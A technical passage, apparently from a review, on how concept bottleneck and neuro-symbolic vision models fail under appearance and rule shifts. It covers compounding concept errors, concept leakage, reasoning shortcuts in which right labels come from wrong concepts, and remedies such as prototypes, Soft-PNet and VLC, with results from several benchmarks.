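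Suppose the rule is "yes if there is a red cube". For a rendered red cube, the detector might give 96% to "red cube" and 4% to other lists, so the model answers "yes" with 96% probability. For a photograph of a worn red block in yellow lamplight, it might give 40% to "red cube", 45% to "brown cube" and 15% to "red ball". The probability of "yes" then falls to 40%, although the rule is still correct.

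By Bayes' rule, the correct p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) · p(c). An appearance shift changes p(x | c) and a proportion shift changes p(c), so either shift changes the correct p(c | x). The detector still computes the p(c | x) it learned from the synthetic images.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested how changes in a photograph's appearance affect three concept bottleneck models built on CLIP. They ran each photograph through the models once clean and once with added noise, blur, fog or similar damage. The photograph's content and the model's final layer stayed the same. Under the harshest damage, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%.

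These models have between 2,048 and 4,589 concepts for ImageNet, and some of those concepts probably have similar meanings, so a change in the top concept is not always a serious mistake. But the fall in accuracy shows that many of the changes mattered. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the final layer on only the most stable concepts, accuracy on moderately damaged ImageNet photographs rose by just 0.7 to 1.3 points.

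### How errors add up

If a rule needs five concepts and the detector reads each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it reads all five correctly in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of images. At 80% accuracy per concept, this falls to 33%.

| Concepts needed | 99% accuracy each | 95% accuracy each | 80% accuracy each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
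| 27 | 76% | 25% | 0.2% |

Errors on different concepts are rarely independent. If each of five concepts is read correctly in 95% of images, the share of images with all five right can be anywhere from 75%, if no two errors fall on the same image, to 95%, if the errors all fall on the same images. At 80% per concept, the range is 0% to 80%.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) studied a rule with 27 concepts using rendered images of completed Sudoku boards. A board is valid if every row, column and block contains each digit exactly once. The model judges these 27 conditions and combines its judgments.

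| | Sharp images | Coarse images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per condition | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with an error, if errors were independent | 50% | 89% |
| Boards with an error, as measured | 25% | 59% |

The errors cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. The model read 99.7% of the digits correctly in the sharp images and 98.9% in the coarse ones. If we instead assume that errors on the 81 digits are independent, about 22% of the sharp boards and 59% of the coarse ones would contain an error, close to the measured figures.

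Some errors do not affect the answer. If a picture fails four of a rule's five conditions, the detector has to misread all four before the model wrongly answers "yes". Two errors can also cancel. If the rule is "a person, and either a bicycle or a car but not both", the model still answers correctly when the detector mistakes the bicycle for a car. A model that always swapped the two would have learned a reasoning shortcut. A single error is most likely to change the answer when a picture barely satisfies a rule or barely breaks it. The hard negatives in COCOLogic-V2 are pictures that barely break a rule.

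Correlated errors can be harder to notice than independent ones. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *What You See Is What You Certify* using FunnyBirds, a set of rendered cartoon birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, eye, foot, tail and wing. They left ten classes out of the training set, but every part still appeared there. A program compared the detected parts with each class's correct list of parts and named a class only if exactly one of the 50 matched.

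On familiar classes, a concept bottleneck model identified each bird part with 94% to 99% accuracy. On new combinations of parts, its accuracy was 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. The program that used these parts to name a class did so for 46% of the images and was wrong in 93% of those cases. The detector had partly inferred each part from the others, so its errors often produced a list of parts that matched a familiar class. Scattered errors would often have produced a list that matched no class, and the program would have abstained.

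Ngo and colleagues also trained a separate network for each part and gave it only a crop of that part. This system named a class for 52% of the images and was wrong in 0.4% of those cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first model because its training labels included parts that the image did not show. After retraining on visible parts only, with a check that each part was present, the first model was still wrong in 60% of the cases where it named a class. Under the same conditions, separate networks given the whole image were wrong in 5.6% of such cases.

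The method helped far less on real traffic signs, where the share of wrong answers fell from 99.8% to 67%. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms. Cropping stops a detector from inferring one part from another but doesn't help it recognise the part itself.

### Which concepts survive a change of appearance

A rule about shape may keep working after a shift that breaks a rule about colour. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) compared how concepts hold up under such shifts, using a detector that divides a scene into "slots", ideally one for each object, and predicts the shape, colour, size and material of the object in each. They trained the detector on one kind of image, then fine-tuned it on another. Without fine-tuning, it generally did poorly on the new images.

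| Trained on | Moved to | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLEVR | Textured CLEVR | Shape 91%, size 98.5%, colour 22% |
| Textured CLEVR | Plain CLEVR | About 90% on all concepts |
| 3D CLEVR | Flat CLEVR | Failed completely |
| Flat CLEVR | 3D CLEVR | Adapted, with colour less distinct than shape and size |
| Flat shapes (dSprites) | 3D shapes (3DShapes) | Shape about 99% |
| 3D shapes (3DShapes) | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Shape adapted |

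If the errors were independent, the detector in the first row would identify both the size and the shape of an object correctly about 90% of the time. A rule about a large red sphere also needs the colour, and the detector would identify all three correctly only 20% of the time.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a detector needs varied textures in training to learn colour robustly. The result in the opposite direction supports this, but colour was also the hardest concept without any shift. When only 1% of the training images had labels, the detector reached 71% on shape and 22% on colour in plain CLEVR. A patterned surface may also have no single colour, which would make its colour label doubtful.

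The detector does not always fail when it moves from 3D to flat images. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that it failed because it had come to depend on shading and other depth cues that flat images lack. But it adapted to the move from 3DShapes to dSprites, which also removes depth. Those images each contain a single object, which may have made the change easier.

None of these transfers involves photographs, so they are only indirect evidence about the move from CLEVR to real blocks on a table. The study's only camera images show skin lesions, and that experiment used photographs for both training and testing. It does show that one poorly detected concept can make a rule fail. Several detectors identified the diagnosis with more than 80% accuracy but were poor at identifying the body part. For the rule "melanoma on the back", which needs both, most systems scored close to zero on F1, a measure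 that combines missed cases and false alarms. When given the true concepts, the same reasoning programs scored almost 1.

A reasoning program can sometimes find the right rule despite noisy concepts. On CLEVR, the rule-learning program Popper recovered the rule "a blue sphere and a yellow cube" from the output of a detector with 79% accuracy on colour and 84% on shape. Applying the rule is harder, because the detector must get two colours and two shapes right, which would happen only 44% of the time if its errors were independent.

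### A blue jay with a yellow crown

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether concept bottleneck models trained on bird photographs recognise an attribute on a species that normally lacks it. It is based on CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used, and contains 38,400 generated images, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

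Such images are hard to generate, because the image generator FLUX.1-dev tends to produce an ordinary blue jay even when the prompt mentions a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images side by side from the same random noise:

1. One prompt describes a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other describes any bird with a yellow crown, which the generator can draw.
2. At each step, the generator predicts which noise to remove from each image. The method averages the two predictions wherever they are similar and keeps them separate elsewhere.
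3. The method gradually loosens this link, so the two images finish independently. The researchers then discard the second image.

The researchers chose 33 species that a bird classifier recognised in every one of 20 generated test pictures, and 45 attributes that a vision-language model could identify reliably. They paired species with new attributes, generated 500 images for each pair, and kept the 50 in which the vision-language model was most confident that the attribute was present. After human checks, 768 pairs remained, with 50 images each.

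The table gives some of the results for the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB training labels. The detector and the final layer train separately in the "independent" model and together in the "joint" model. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number.

| | Detected the new attribute | Still detected the removed attribute | Accuracy on real CUB photographs |
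|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent, with labels for each photograph | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. A coin toss is a poor baseline, because a cautious detector can score far below 50% just by answering "absent" most of the time, which is almost exactly what the separate networks did. Comparing the first two columns is more informative, because it shows that the independent and joint models detected the removed attribute more often than the new one, while the concept embedding model clearly responded to the change.

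A later test did not reproduce the concept embedding model's advantage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six concept models on SUB. Five of them had a concept accuracy of about 95% on CUB, but on SUB the six models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of the images. The concept embedding model detected it in 33% and still detected the removed attribute in 48%.

#### How a detector can infer an attribute from the species

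The training labels make it easy to infer attributes from the species. Koh and colleagues found the labels for individual photographs noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the same list. If more than half of the crows in the data had the label "black wings", every crow got it. The correct concepts in the training set then depend only on the species s, and a detector can compute

p(c | x) = Σ p(c | s) · p(s | x)

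by recognising the species and looking up its list. This shortcut gets every concept right whenever the species is right, without examining the crown or the wings separately. Ordinary CUB test photographs cannot expose it, because they show the same species and use the same lists. For a blue jay with a yellow crown, it still gives "blue crown".

The accuracies in the last column of the SUB table therefore partly measure how well a model recalls the species lists. People score only 79% there because they labelled the attributes they could see, which may differ from the list for the bird's species.

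Species-level labels are only part of the cause. With separate labels for each photograph, the independent model did no better at detecting new attributes. The species still predicts most attributes in those labels, so the shortcut remains useful. CLIP and similar networks, which were not trained on the CUB lists, also tended towards the attribute that had been removed. When they had to choose among the possible colours or patterns, they picked the removed one 18% to 27% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. They picked the new one 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

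Training the detector to use the right region may help. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, added outlines of the relevant regions to the training data. They trained their model to respond more strongly to a disturbance in a concept's region than to one in another region. It outperformed twelve other concept bottleneck models on a measure of whether concepts rest on the right part of the image, beating the best competitor on each of six datasets by 9 to 42 points.

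#### Could the generated images be to blame?

The training images are photographs, while SUB's test images are generated and also show new combinations of attributes. Part of the drop from 96% to 41% could therefore be due to generator artefacts or to the images' different look.

The results do not fit a model that only looks up each species' listed attributes. Such a model would have kept the removed attribute in nearly every image and almost never detected the new one. The independent model did so in 48% and 41% of the images. It may have partly recognised the new crown, taken the edited bird for another species, or responded oddly to generated images. It quite likely mistook the species in some cases, since people recognised the original species in more than 90% of the images for only 10 of the 33 species.

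Unedited generated birds would be a useful control, but Bader and colleagues do not report how the concept bottleneck models perform on them. If a model classified the crown of an unedited generated blue jay correctly 96% of the time, the generator's style could hardly explain the drop.

FunnyBirds partly substitutes for this control. The same software rendered its familiar and its new birds, yet accuracy on tails fell from at least 94% to 26%, so new combinations alone can cause a large drop. But the FunnyBirds models were trained on renderings, so their results cannot show how much artefacts contributed to the results on SUB.

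### Evidence that concepts can help

Koh and colleagues reported in 2020 that concept bottleneck models can be more robust than standard networks to a change of background. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) found the same with a different test in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and placed them on coloured backgrounds. They assigned each species a colour, and the background matched it 80% of the time in training but only 30% of the time in the shifted test.

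The proposed model, coop-CBM, has an additional output that predicts the species directly during training, but the final answer still comes from the concepts. An extra training term keeps the internal features of different concepts separate.

| | Backgrounds as in training | Shifted backgrounds | Damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 86.9% | 27.7% | 63.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 81.1% | 30.9% | 62.3% |
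| Joint bottleneck | 83.6% | 32.9% | 63.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.0% | 34.0% | 63.6% |
| coop-CBM with the extra term | 85.8% | 36.2% | 64.9% |

Every concept-based model did better than the standard network on the shifted backgrounds, by 3 to 9 points. This may be because several species share a concept such as "black wings" but appear against different background colours, which makes the wings a simpler cue for the concept than a long list of colours. But the concept-based models still lost about 50 points, compared with 59 for the standard network. On photographs with noise, blur, fog and similar damage, most of their advantage disappeared.

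Zhang and colleagues found no such advantage three years later. They compared their three concept bottleneck models with a linear classifier that used the same CLIP features without concepts. The linear classifier was more accurate than all three models on both clean and damaged photographs.

Protection against a misleading background also depends on the list of concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes tests on land birds and water birds, with each type shown against its usual background in training. When the list included background concepts, the models used them. Retraining with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy on the difficult combinations of bird and background by 6 to 13 points. A bottleneck makes background concepts easier to find and remove, but it does not stop the model from using those on the list, or the detector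 from using the background to infer "black wings".

### Separating faults of the model from faults of the data

In real datasets, it is often unclear whether errors come from the architecture or the concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues built synthetic benchmarks to separate the two. Besides the Sudoku boards, they rendered fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. They set the rule that determines a robot's type from the shapes of a few body parts, so they know which concepts matter and can replace any wrong reading with the true value.

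One problem was detecting concepts from the images. A standard concept bottleneck model that had all the relevant concepts classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. It did no better than guessing at whether a robot had knees. Correcting at most one concept per robot raised its overall accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting the others added almost nothing.

Another fault was that the training images showed only six of the ten varieties of robot feet. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat, but when the concept list named those six varieties instead of the general shape, it had no entry for the feet of 40% of the test robots. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointy feet" as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%. With the incomplete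 list, three more elaborate architectures also failed to beat the ordinary network, although they can pass on image information beyond the listed concepts.

This can easily happen when moving from synthetic images to photographs. If an object library contains six kinds of chair, a list based on it would have no entry for a seventh kind in a photograph.

Skirzyński and colleagues exposed architectural faults by giving different models the same complete list of concepts and the same corrections. In this test, the rule made 87.5% of the robots Glorps. Correcting up to three concepts per robot raised the standard model's accuracy from 83.9% to 96.6%. ProbCBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, stayed at about 87%. It represents a corrected concept by one learned vector for "present" and another for "absent". The two vectors were nearly identical for concepts that its detector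 could not recognise, so correcting those concepts hardly changed the answer.

The benchmarks also revealed models that violate the two-stage formula's assumption that the label depends on the image only through the concepts. The final layer often receives scores such as 0.62 or 0.71, and the differences between them can carry other information about the image, an effect researchers call leakage.

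When CLIP supplied the concept labels for the robots, correcting the concepts lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15 points on average. Skirzyński and colleagues then rounded the model's own concept scores to 0 or 1, which left every yes-or-no answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the final layer had relied on the exact scores.

The same thing happened with real photographs. On CUB, correcting every concept lowered the share of birds identified correctly from 84.8% to 44.5% for a model with automatically labelled concepts. It raised the share from 39.6% to 70.6% for a model with human labels for each photograph. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

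These results limit what we can learn from replacing the detected concepts with the true ones, an otherwise useful test for photographs. If accuracy recovers, the detector caused the errors. If accuracy stays low, the list may lack a concept or the rule may be wrong, but the final layer may also have learned to depend on leaked information that the replacement removes. Rounding the model's own concept scores first, as Skirzyński and colleagues did, shows how much of the lost accuracy comes from leakage.

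## Correct answers from wrong concepts

A detector can misidentify the same concept in every image and still lead to the right answer every time, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal the error. The risk is greatest in neuro-symbolic models, because developers usually train them on final labels alone to avoid the cost of labelling every concept. Training then rewards any concept predictions from which the rules derive the right label, even if those predictions are wrong.

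Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define this failure using two functions. Let g be the true list of concepts in an image. The function α gives the list that the detector reports when the true list is g, and β gives the label that the rules assign to a list. The detector has learned a reasoning shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g

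The first condition means that every training label comes out right, and the second means that some concepts are wrong. The misread list may never occur in the training data, in which case the error stays hidden until an image with that list appears.

### Four ways to read a bit

Suppose that an image shows two handwritten bits, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. A single detector reads both bits, so it treats a 0 the same way in either position. It can read a handwritten 0 as either 0 or 1, and likewise a handwritten 1, which gives four possible mappings. The table shows how many of the four possible images get the right label with each mapping, under this rule and under a different one.

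| What the detector does | "Exactly one bit is 1" | "Both bits are 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every bit correctly | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Flips every bit | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Always reports 0 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Always reports 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Of the four options, only the correct one and the full flip fit every label under the first rule. If the image shows 0 and 1, the flipped detector reports 1 and 0, which still contains exactly one 1. With this flip, the model has perfect label accuracy even though it gets every bit wrong, and more training images cannot change this.

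Reusing the detector with the second rule exposes the error. The flipped detector classifies two 0s as two 1s, so the model outputs "yes", and it outputs "no" for two 1s. The model is correct only on the two mixed images. Training under the second rule from the start would have ruled out the flip.

The number of shortcuts also depends on how freely the detector can map images to concepts. A detector that processes the whole image at once can output any of the four pairs for each of the four images, which gives 4⁴ = 256 mappings. For each image, two pairs give the right label under the first rule, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings label every image correctly, and 15 of them are shortcuts. In general, if M lists of concepts share a label, such a detector can map them to each other in Mᴹ ways without changing the label.

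### Pedestrians and red lights

The same thing can happen in a driving system with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Three of the four combinations of these concepts mean "stop", so 3³ = 27 mappings from true to detected combinations fit every label, and 26 of them are wrong. Under one wrong mapping, the detector reports only a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, a red light, or both. The car still stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian alone, it gives a nonexistent red light as the reason.

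Marconato and colleagues then use the detector in an ambulance, which may drive on in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the detector mistakenly reports a red light and no pedestrian, from which the rules correctly derive "go".

Unlike the colour rule for cubes and balls, which fails as soon as red balls appear, confusing pedestrians with red lights gives the right action for every combination of the two. Only a rule shift can therefore expose the confusion, not a proportion shift. For the same reason, a matched set of photographs needs concept labels as well as "stop" and "go" labels to reveal it, however good the match.

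### Where the ambiguity comes from

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the problem as a set of constraints, with each training label restricting which concept the detector's outputs can stand for. A solver then looks for a second assignment of concepts to outputs that satisfies all the constraints. If it finds one, the task allows a reasoning shortcut.

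One cause of correct answers from wrong concepts is symmetry in the rules. A Sudoku board stays valid if every 1 becomes a 2 and every 2 a 1, so labels of "valid" and "invalid" cannot establish which digit is which. Other symmetries involve more than two values. Suppose that three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each value in a sequence to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. No two values can trade places without breaking a rule, but all three can rotate: 0, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1. Checking every possible swap would miss these two shortcuts. Tying any one output to its correct value removes both.

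Missing combinations are another cause. In the task MNIST-Half, which uses handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the model sees pairs of digits labelled with their sum. The training pairs are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. The first two settle 0 and 1, but the others allow three readings:

| Digit in the image | Correct reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
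| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

All three give sums of 5 and 6. Adding one more pair, 3 and 4 with the sum 7, would eliminate both shortcuts, because one gives 5 for it and the other gives 3. Requiring the detector to use each digit exactly once would also eliminate them, since both use some digit twice. Unlike the pedestrian confusion, these shortcuts fail under a proportion shift.

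Ambiguity also arises when the rules split the concepts into independent groups. Takemura and colleagues give an example with four outputs that stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order. One rule requires the first and last to add up to 3, and the other requires the same of the middle two. The first output can take any of the four values, which determines the last, and the second can then take either of the two remaining values. Eight assignments therefore satisfy both rules, and seven of them are wrong. Fixing one of the middle outputs leaves two assignments, because the first and last can still be swapped. Each group therefore needs at least one concept label.

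*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks known to allow reasoning shortcuts. It includes a program that counts the mappings before anyone trains a model. The table gives the program's counts for images of three bits, which include the correct mapping.

| Training data | "An odd number of bits are 1" | "All three bits are 1" |
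|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 24 | 6 |
| One image | 192 | 48 if the answer is yes, 336 if it is no |

The detector can put the three bits in any of six orders and treat each bit in one of the four ways described above, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 mappings. With all eight combinations, only the six mappings that just reorder the bits fit the rule "all three bits are 1". Under the odd-number rule, the detector can also flip any two bits. Each order then has four options, flipping no bits or one of the three pairs, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 mappings. A single "no" under the rule "all three bits are 1" excludes very few mappings, because seven of the eight combinations give that answer.

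Takemura and colleagues ran their solver on eight tasks from rsbench. On MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training pairs contain either two even or two odd digits, it found 35 shortcuts, or one if the detector has to use each digit exactly once. On the two driving tasks, it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. That figure overstates the problem in the full datasets, since the solver used only two to eight invented examples for each of these tasks, and adding examples can only remove shortcuts.

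An automatic repair fixes one concept after another until no shortcut remains. On the photographic driving task it had to fix all 21 concepts, so it saved no labelling. It failed on the rendered driving task, which is puzzling because each step fixes a concept not yet fixed, so 21 steps should always be enough. The failure probably comes more from the implementation or the encoding of the task than from the task itself.

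#### When the model also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model usually learns from data the rule that turns concepts into a label, so the rule can be wrong as well as the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right labels for the training pairs, 0, 0 and 1, even though both the concepts and the rule are wrong. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, and the model answers incorrectly. In the paper's experiments, remedies that work when the rule is fixed often failed when the model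 had to learn it.

### The same traffic rules in photographs and renderings

Two of the rsbench tasks use the same traffic rules on different kinds of image. BDD-OIA contains dashcam photographs, and SDD-OIA contains traffic scenes rendered with the 3D software Blender. In both, the model must decide which of four actions are possible: going forward, stopping, turning left and turning right.

| | BDD-OIA | SDD-OIA |
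|---|---|---|
| Images | Dashcam photographs, 720 × 1280 pixels | Blender renderings, 469 × 387 pixels |
| Concepts | 21, such as green light, stop sign and pedestrian | The same |
| Rules | For example, a red light, stop sign or obstacle means "stop" | The same by default |
| Choice of scenes | Whatever the cameras recorded | A program picks the actions, then concepts that lead to them, then renders the scene |
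| New combinations on demand | No | Yes |

Bortolotti and colleagues made the rendered version of BDD-OIA because reasoning shortcuts are most harmful outside the training distribution, and researchers can't control what BDD-OIA's 22,924 photographs contain. They can't get dashcam photographs of pedestrians at green lights during an emergency on demand, but with a rendering program they can leave such a combination out of the training set and include it in the test set.

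The two datasets share the same concepts and rules, but their individual scenes don't correspond. The program starts from the actions, so the concepts may not appear in the same proportions as on real roads.

The table gives results for models trained and tested on SDD-OIA renderings. The scores are F1 values, where 1 is perfect. Collapse is the share of possible concept readings that the model never uses, so a high value means it merges many concepts. In the last column, the ambulance's rules replace the usual ones.

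| | Actions | Concepts | Collapse | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The first two models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, are neuro-symbolic. DeepProbLog combines logical rules with probabilities, and Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Both choose the right actions fairly reliably, even though their concepts are often wrong. Their high collapse is consistent with the idea that they merge concepts with the same consequence. Under the emergency rules, DeepProbLog loses 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lose 10. They would lose nothing if their concepts were correct, because the new rules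 are also correct.

The other rows are harder to interpret. The ordinary network has no explicit rules to exchange, so its 46-point drop may mean it learned the old rules, whatever its concepts were. The concept scores of the last two models come from a separate method that searches their internal activations for each concept, which adds noise. The bottleneck model had concept labels for about 700 images and reached the best concept score but was the worst at choosing actions. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its linear final layer, which cannot express the traffic rules.

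### One labelled example per concept

Ambiguity shrinks when a model must satisfy several sets of rules at once, when the training set contains more combinations, or when the detector must process each object separately. Bortolotti and colleagues consider concept labels the only remedy that works in general. Labelling all 21 concepts in 16,082 training photographs is expensive, so it matters in practice how few labels are enough.

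Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use as little as one labelled image per concept. A network f turns each image, or the relevant part of it, into a vector. The average vector of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype, z. The probability that a new image x shows concept c depends on the distance to each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − z_k‖²)

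where the sum runs over all the concepts k that exclude one another, such as the ten digits. Suppose that only "3" and "8" are possible, and a handwritten digit has a squared distance of 1 from the first prototype and 3 from the second. The detector then gives "3" a probability of 88%. Training pushes the network to satisfy the rules as before, but each correction now also depends on how close the image is to each prototype. To adopt a shortcut that reads 3s as 8s, the network would have to move all the unlabelled 3s away from the labelled one that they resemble.

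The table shows DeepProbLog's F1 score on concepts. The Kand-Logic task uses drawn triangles, squares and circles in three colours, and its labels depend on which shapes and colours match. The middle column is a control in which the detector trained on the labelled images beforehand but used no prototypes.

| | Concept labels | Standard training | Training on the labelled images first | Prototypes |
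|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | One image per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Kand-Logic | One image per concept | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 photographs, all 21 concepts each | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the prototypes clearly matter. On Kand-Logic, the control does almost as well, so nearly all of the gain comes from the labels themselves. On the photographs, the score doubles but stays very low, although the model received 126 fully labelled images. The standard deviation between training runs was about 0.15, nearly twice the gain. The clearest improvement was that the model merged fewer concepts (collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35), though it still got most of them wrong.

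The supporting theory assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster around one prototype. This is plausible for digits and almost certain for drawn red triangles. Pedestrians in dashcam photographs vary in size, pose and lighting, and take up a small part of a picture that may show several other concepts, so the assumption fits them less well. This probably explains much of the difference, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia did not test it separately.

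DeepProbLog scored 0.08 on the photographs and 0.49 on the renderings, with the same concepts and rules. The gap suggests that the photographs are harder, but how much of it is due to the image type is unclear. The two figures come from different papers with different training set-ups, and the concepts occur in different proportions.

The amount of data without concept labels also matters. Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the concept-labelled photographs from BDD-OIA and gradually added others that had only action labels. Concept recognition stayed steady in a model with prototypes but got worse in a standard DeepProbLog model, because a growing share of the standard model's training rewarded any set of concepts that produced the right action.

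Prototypes also work best with a labelled example of every concept. The score on Kand-Logic fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one concept without a labelled example, and to 0.42 when they left two without one.

Other remedies required more labels or worked less consistently. On MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling every 4 and every 9 in the training set left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.01. Making the network also reconstruct the image gave 0.07. Combining both measures with a penalty on overconfident concept predictions gave 0.98, but only 0.35 with another common way of training on rules.

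### Searching among the readings that fit the label

In September 2026, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combined prototypes with a search over possible readings. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's method needs the rules as a mathematical penalty that a network can train on, which someone has to design for each task. The new method, Soft-PNet, replaces the penalty with a stored list:

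1. Before training, a program generates many lists of concepts and works out the label of each.
2. For each training image, the method picks several lists that have the right label.
3. It scores them by how close the image lies to the prototypes of the listed concepts. It also tries random replacements with the same label and tends to keep those that score better.
4. The best lists count most in a weighted average, which gives a target probability for every concept. The detector then trains to match these targets.

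Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. For an image of a 3 followed by a 7, only the pair 3 and 7 has prototypes close to the image in both positions.

| Accuracy | Search without prototypes | Prototypes with a rule penalty | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, digits | 27% | 85% | 96% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, sums | 5% | 74% | 93% |
| Visual Sudoku, digits | 32% | 99% | 99% |
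| Visual Sudoku, boards | 76% | 91% | 90% |
| Kand-Logic, shapes and colours | Not tested | 91% | 90% |

The first column shows examples of reasoning shortcuts. On small Sudoku boards of handwritten digits, the search without prototypes classified 76% of the boards correctly but misread two thirds of the digits. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the test pairs combine an even digit with an odd one, which never happens in training, so the misreadings no longer cancelled out and only 5% of the sums were correct.

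Soft-PNet's lead over the rule penalty on MNIST-EvenOdd is somewhat uncertain. Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported 98% digit accuracy for the same combination of prototypes and penalty, while Galván-López and colleagues measured 85%. The lower figure is an average over ten runs that differed widely, so some of them probably learned shortcuts. The methods perform about equally on the other two tasks, and Soft-PNet's main benefit is that nobody has to design a penalty. It also halved the training time on Sudoku.

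When Galván-López and colleagues removed parts of the method, accuracy on Sudoku boards fell from 90% to 60% without the prototypes, and to 51% with only one candidate list per image. These results suggest that the method needs both the prototypes and more than one candidate list, although the researchers concluded that the prototypes matter most. None of the three tasks uses photographs. The researchers name BDD-OIA as a next step, so it is unknown whether Soft-PNet would do better there than the 0.16 of plain prototypes.

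### Exact rules on recognised concepts

A large vision-language model already recognises many concepts, so developers can use it as the detector without training it on final labels. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) presents such a system, called VLC. The vision-language model lists the objects in the image, and a logical circuit compiled from the rules computes the answer from that list. The circuit has no learned parts and always applies the rules correctly.

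The researchers compared VLC with end-to-end fine-tuning, in which the model trains on images and final answers and must learn the reasoning itself. They used three rsbench tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, deciding whether an odd number of handwritten bits are 1, and checking whether all drawn objects of the same shape have the same colour. The fine-tuned model trained on images with three objects and was tested on images with three, five and seven, under the same rules. This tests a shift in content rather than a shift from synthetic images to photographs.

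All the systems in the table use Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model from 2025. In the last row, the model was fine-tuned to recognise the objects in the three-object images, and the circuit still did the reasoning.

| Accuracy with 3, 5 and 7 objects | Addition | Odd number of 1s | Same shape, same colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers | 80%, 3%, 1% | 100%, 47%, 52% | 100%, 64%, 58% |
| VLC | 55%, 58%, 52% | 97%, 73%, 60% | 96%, 90%, 92% |
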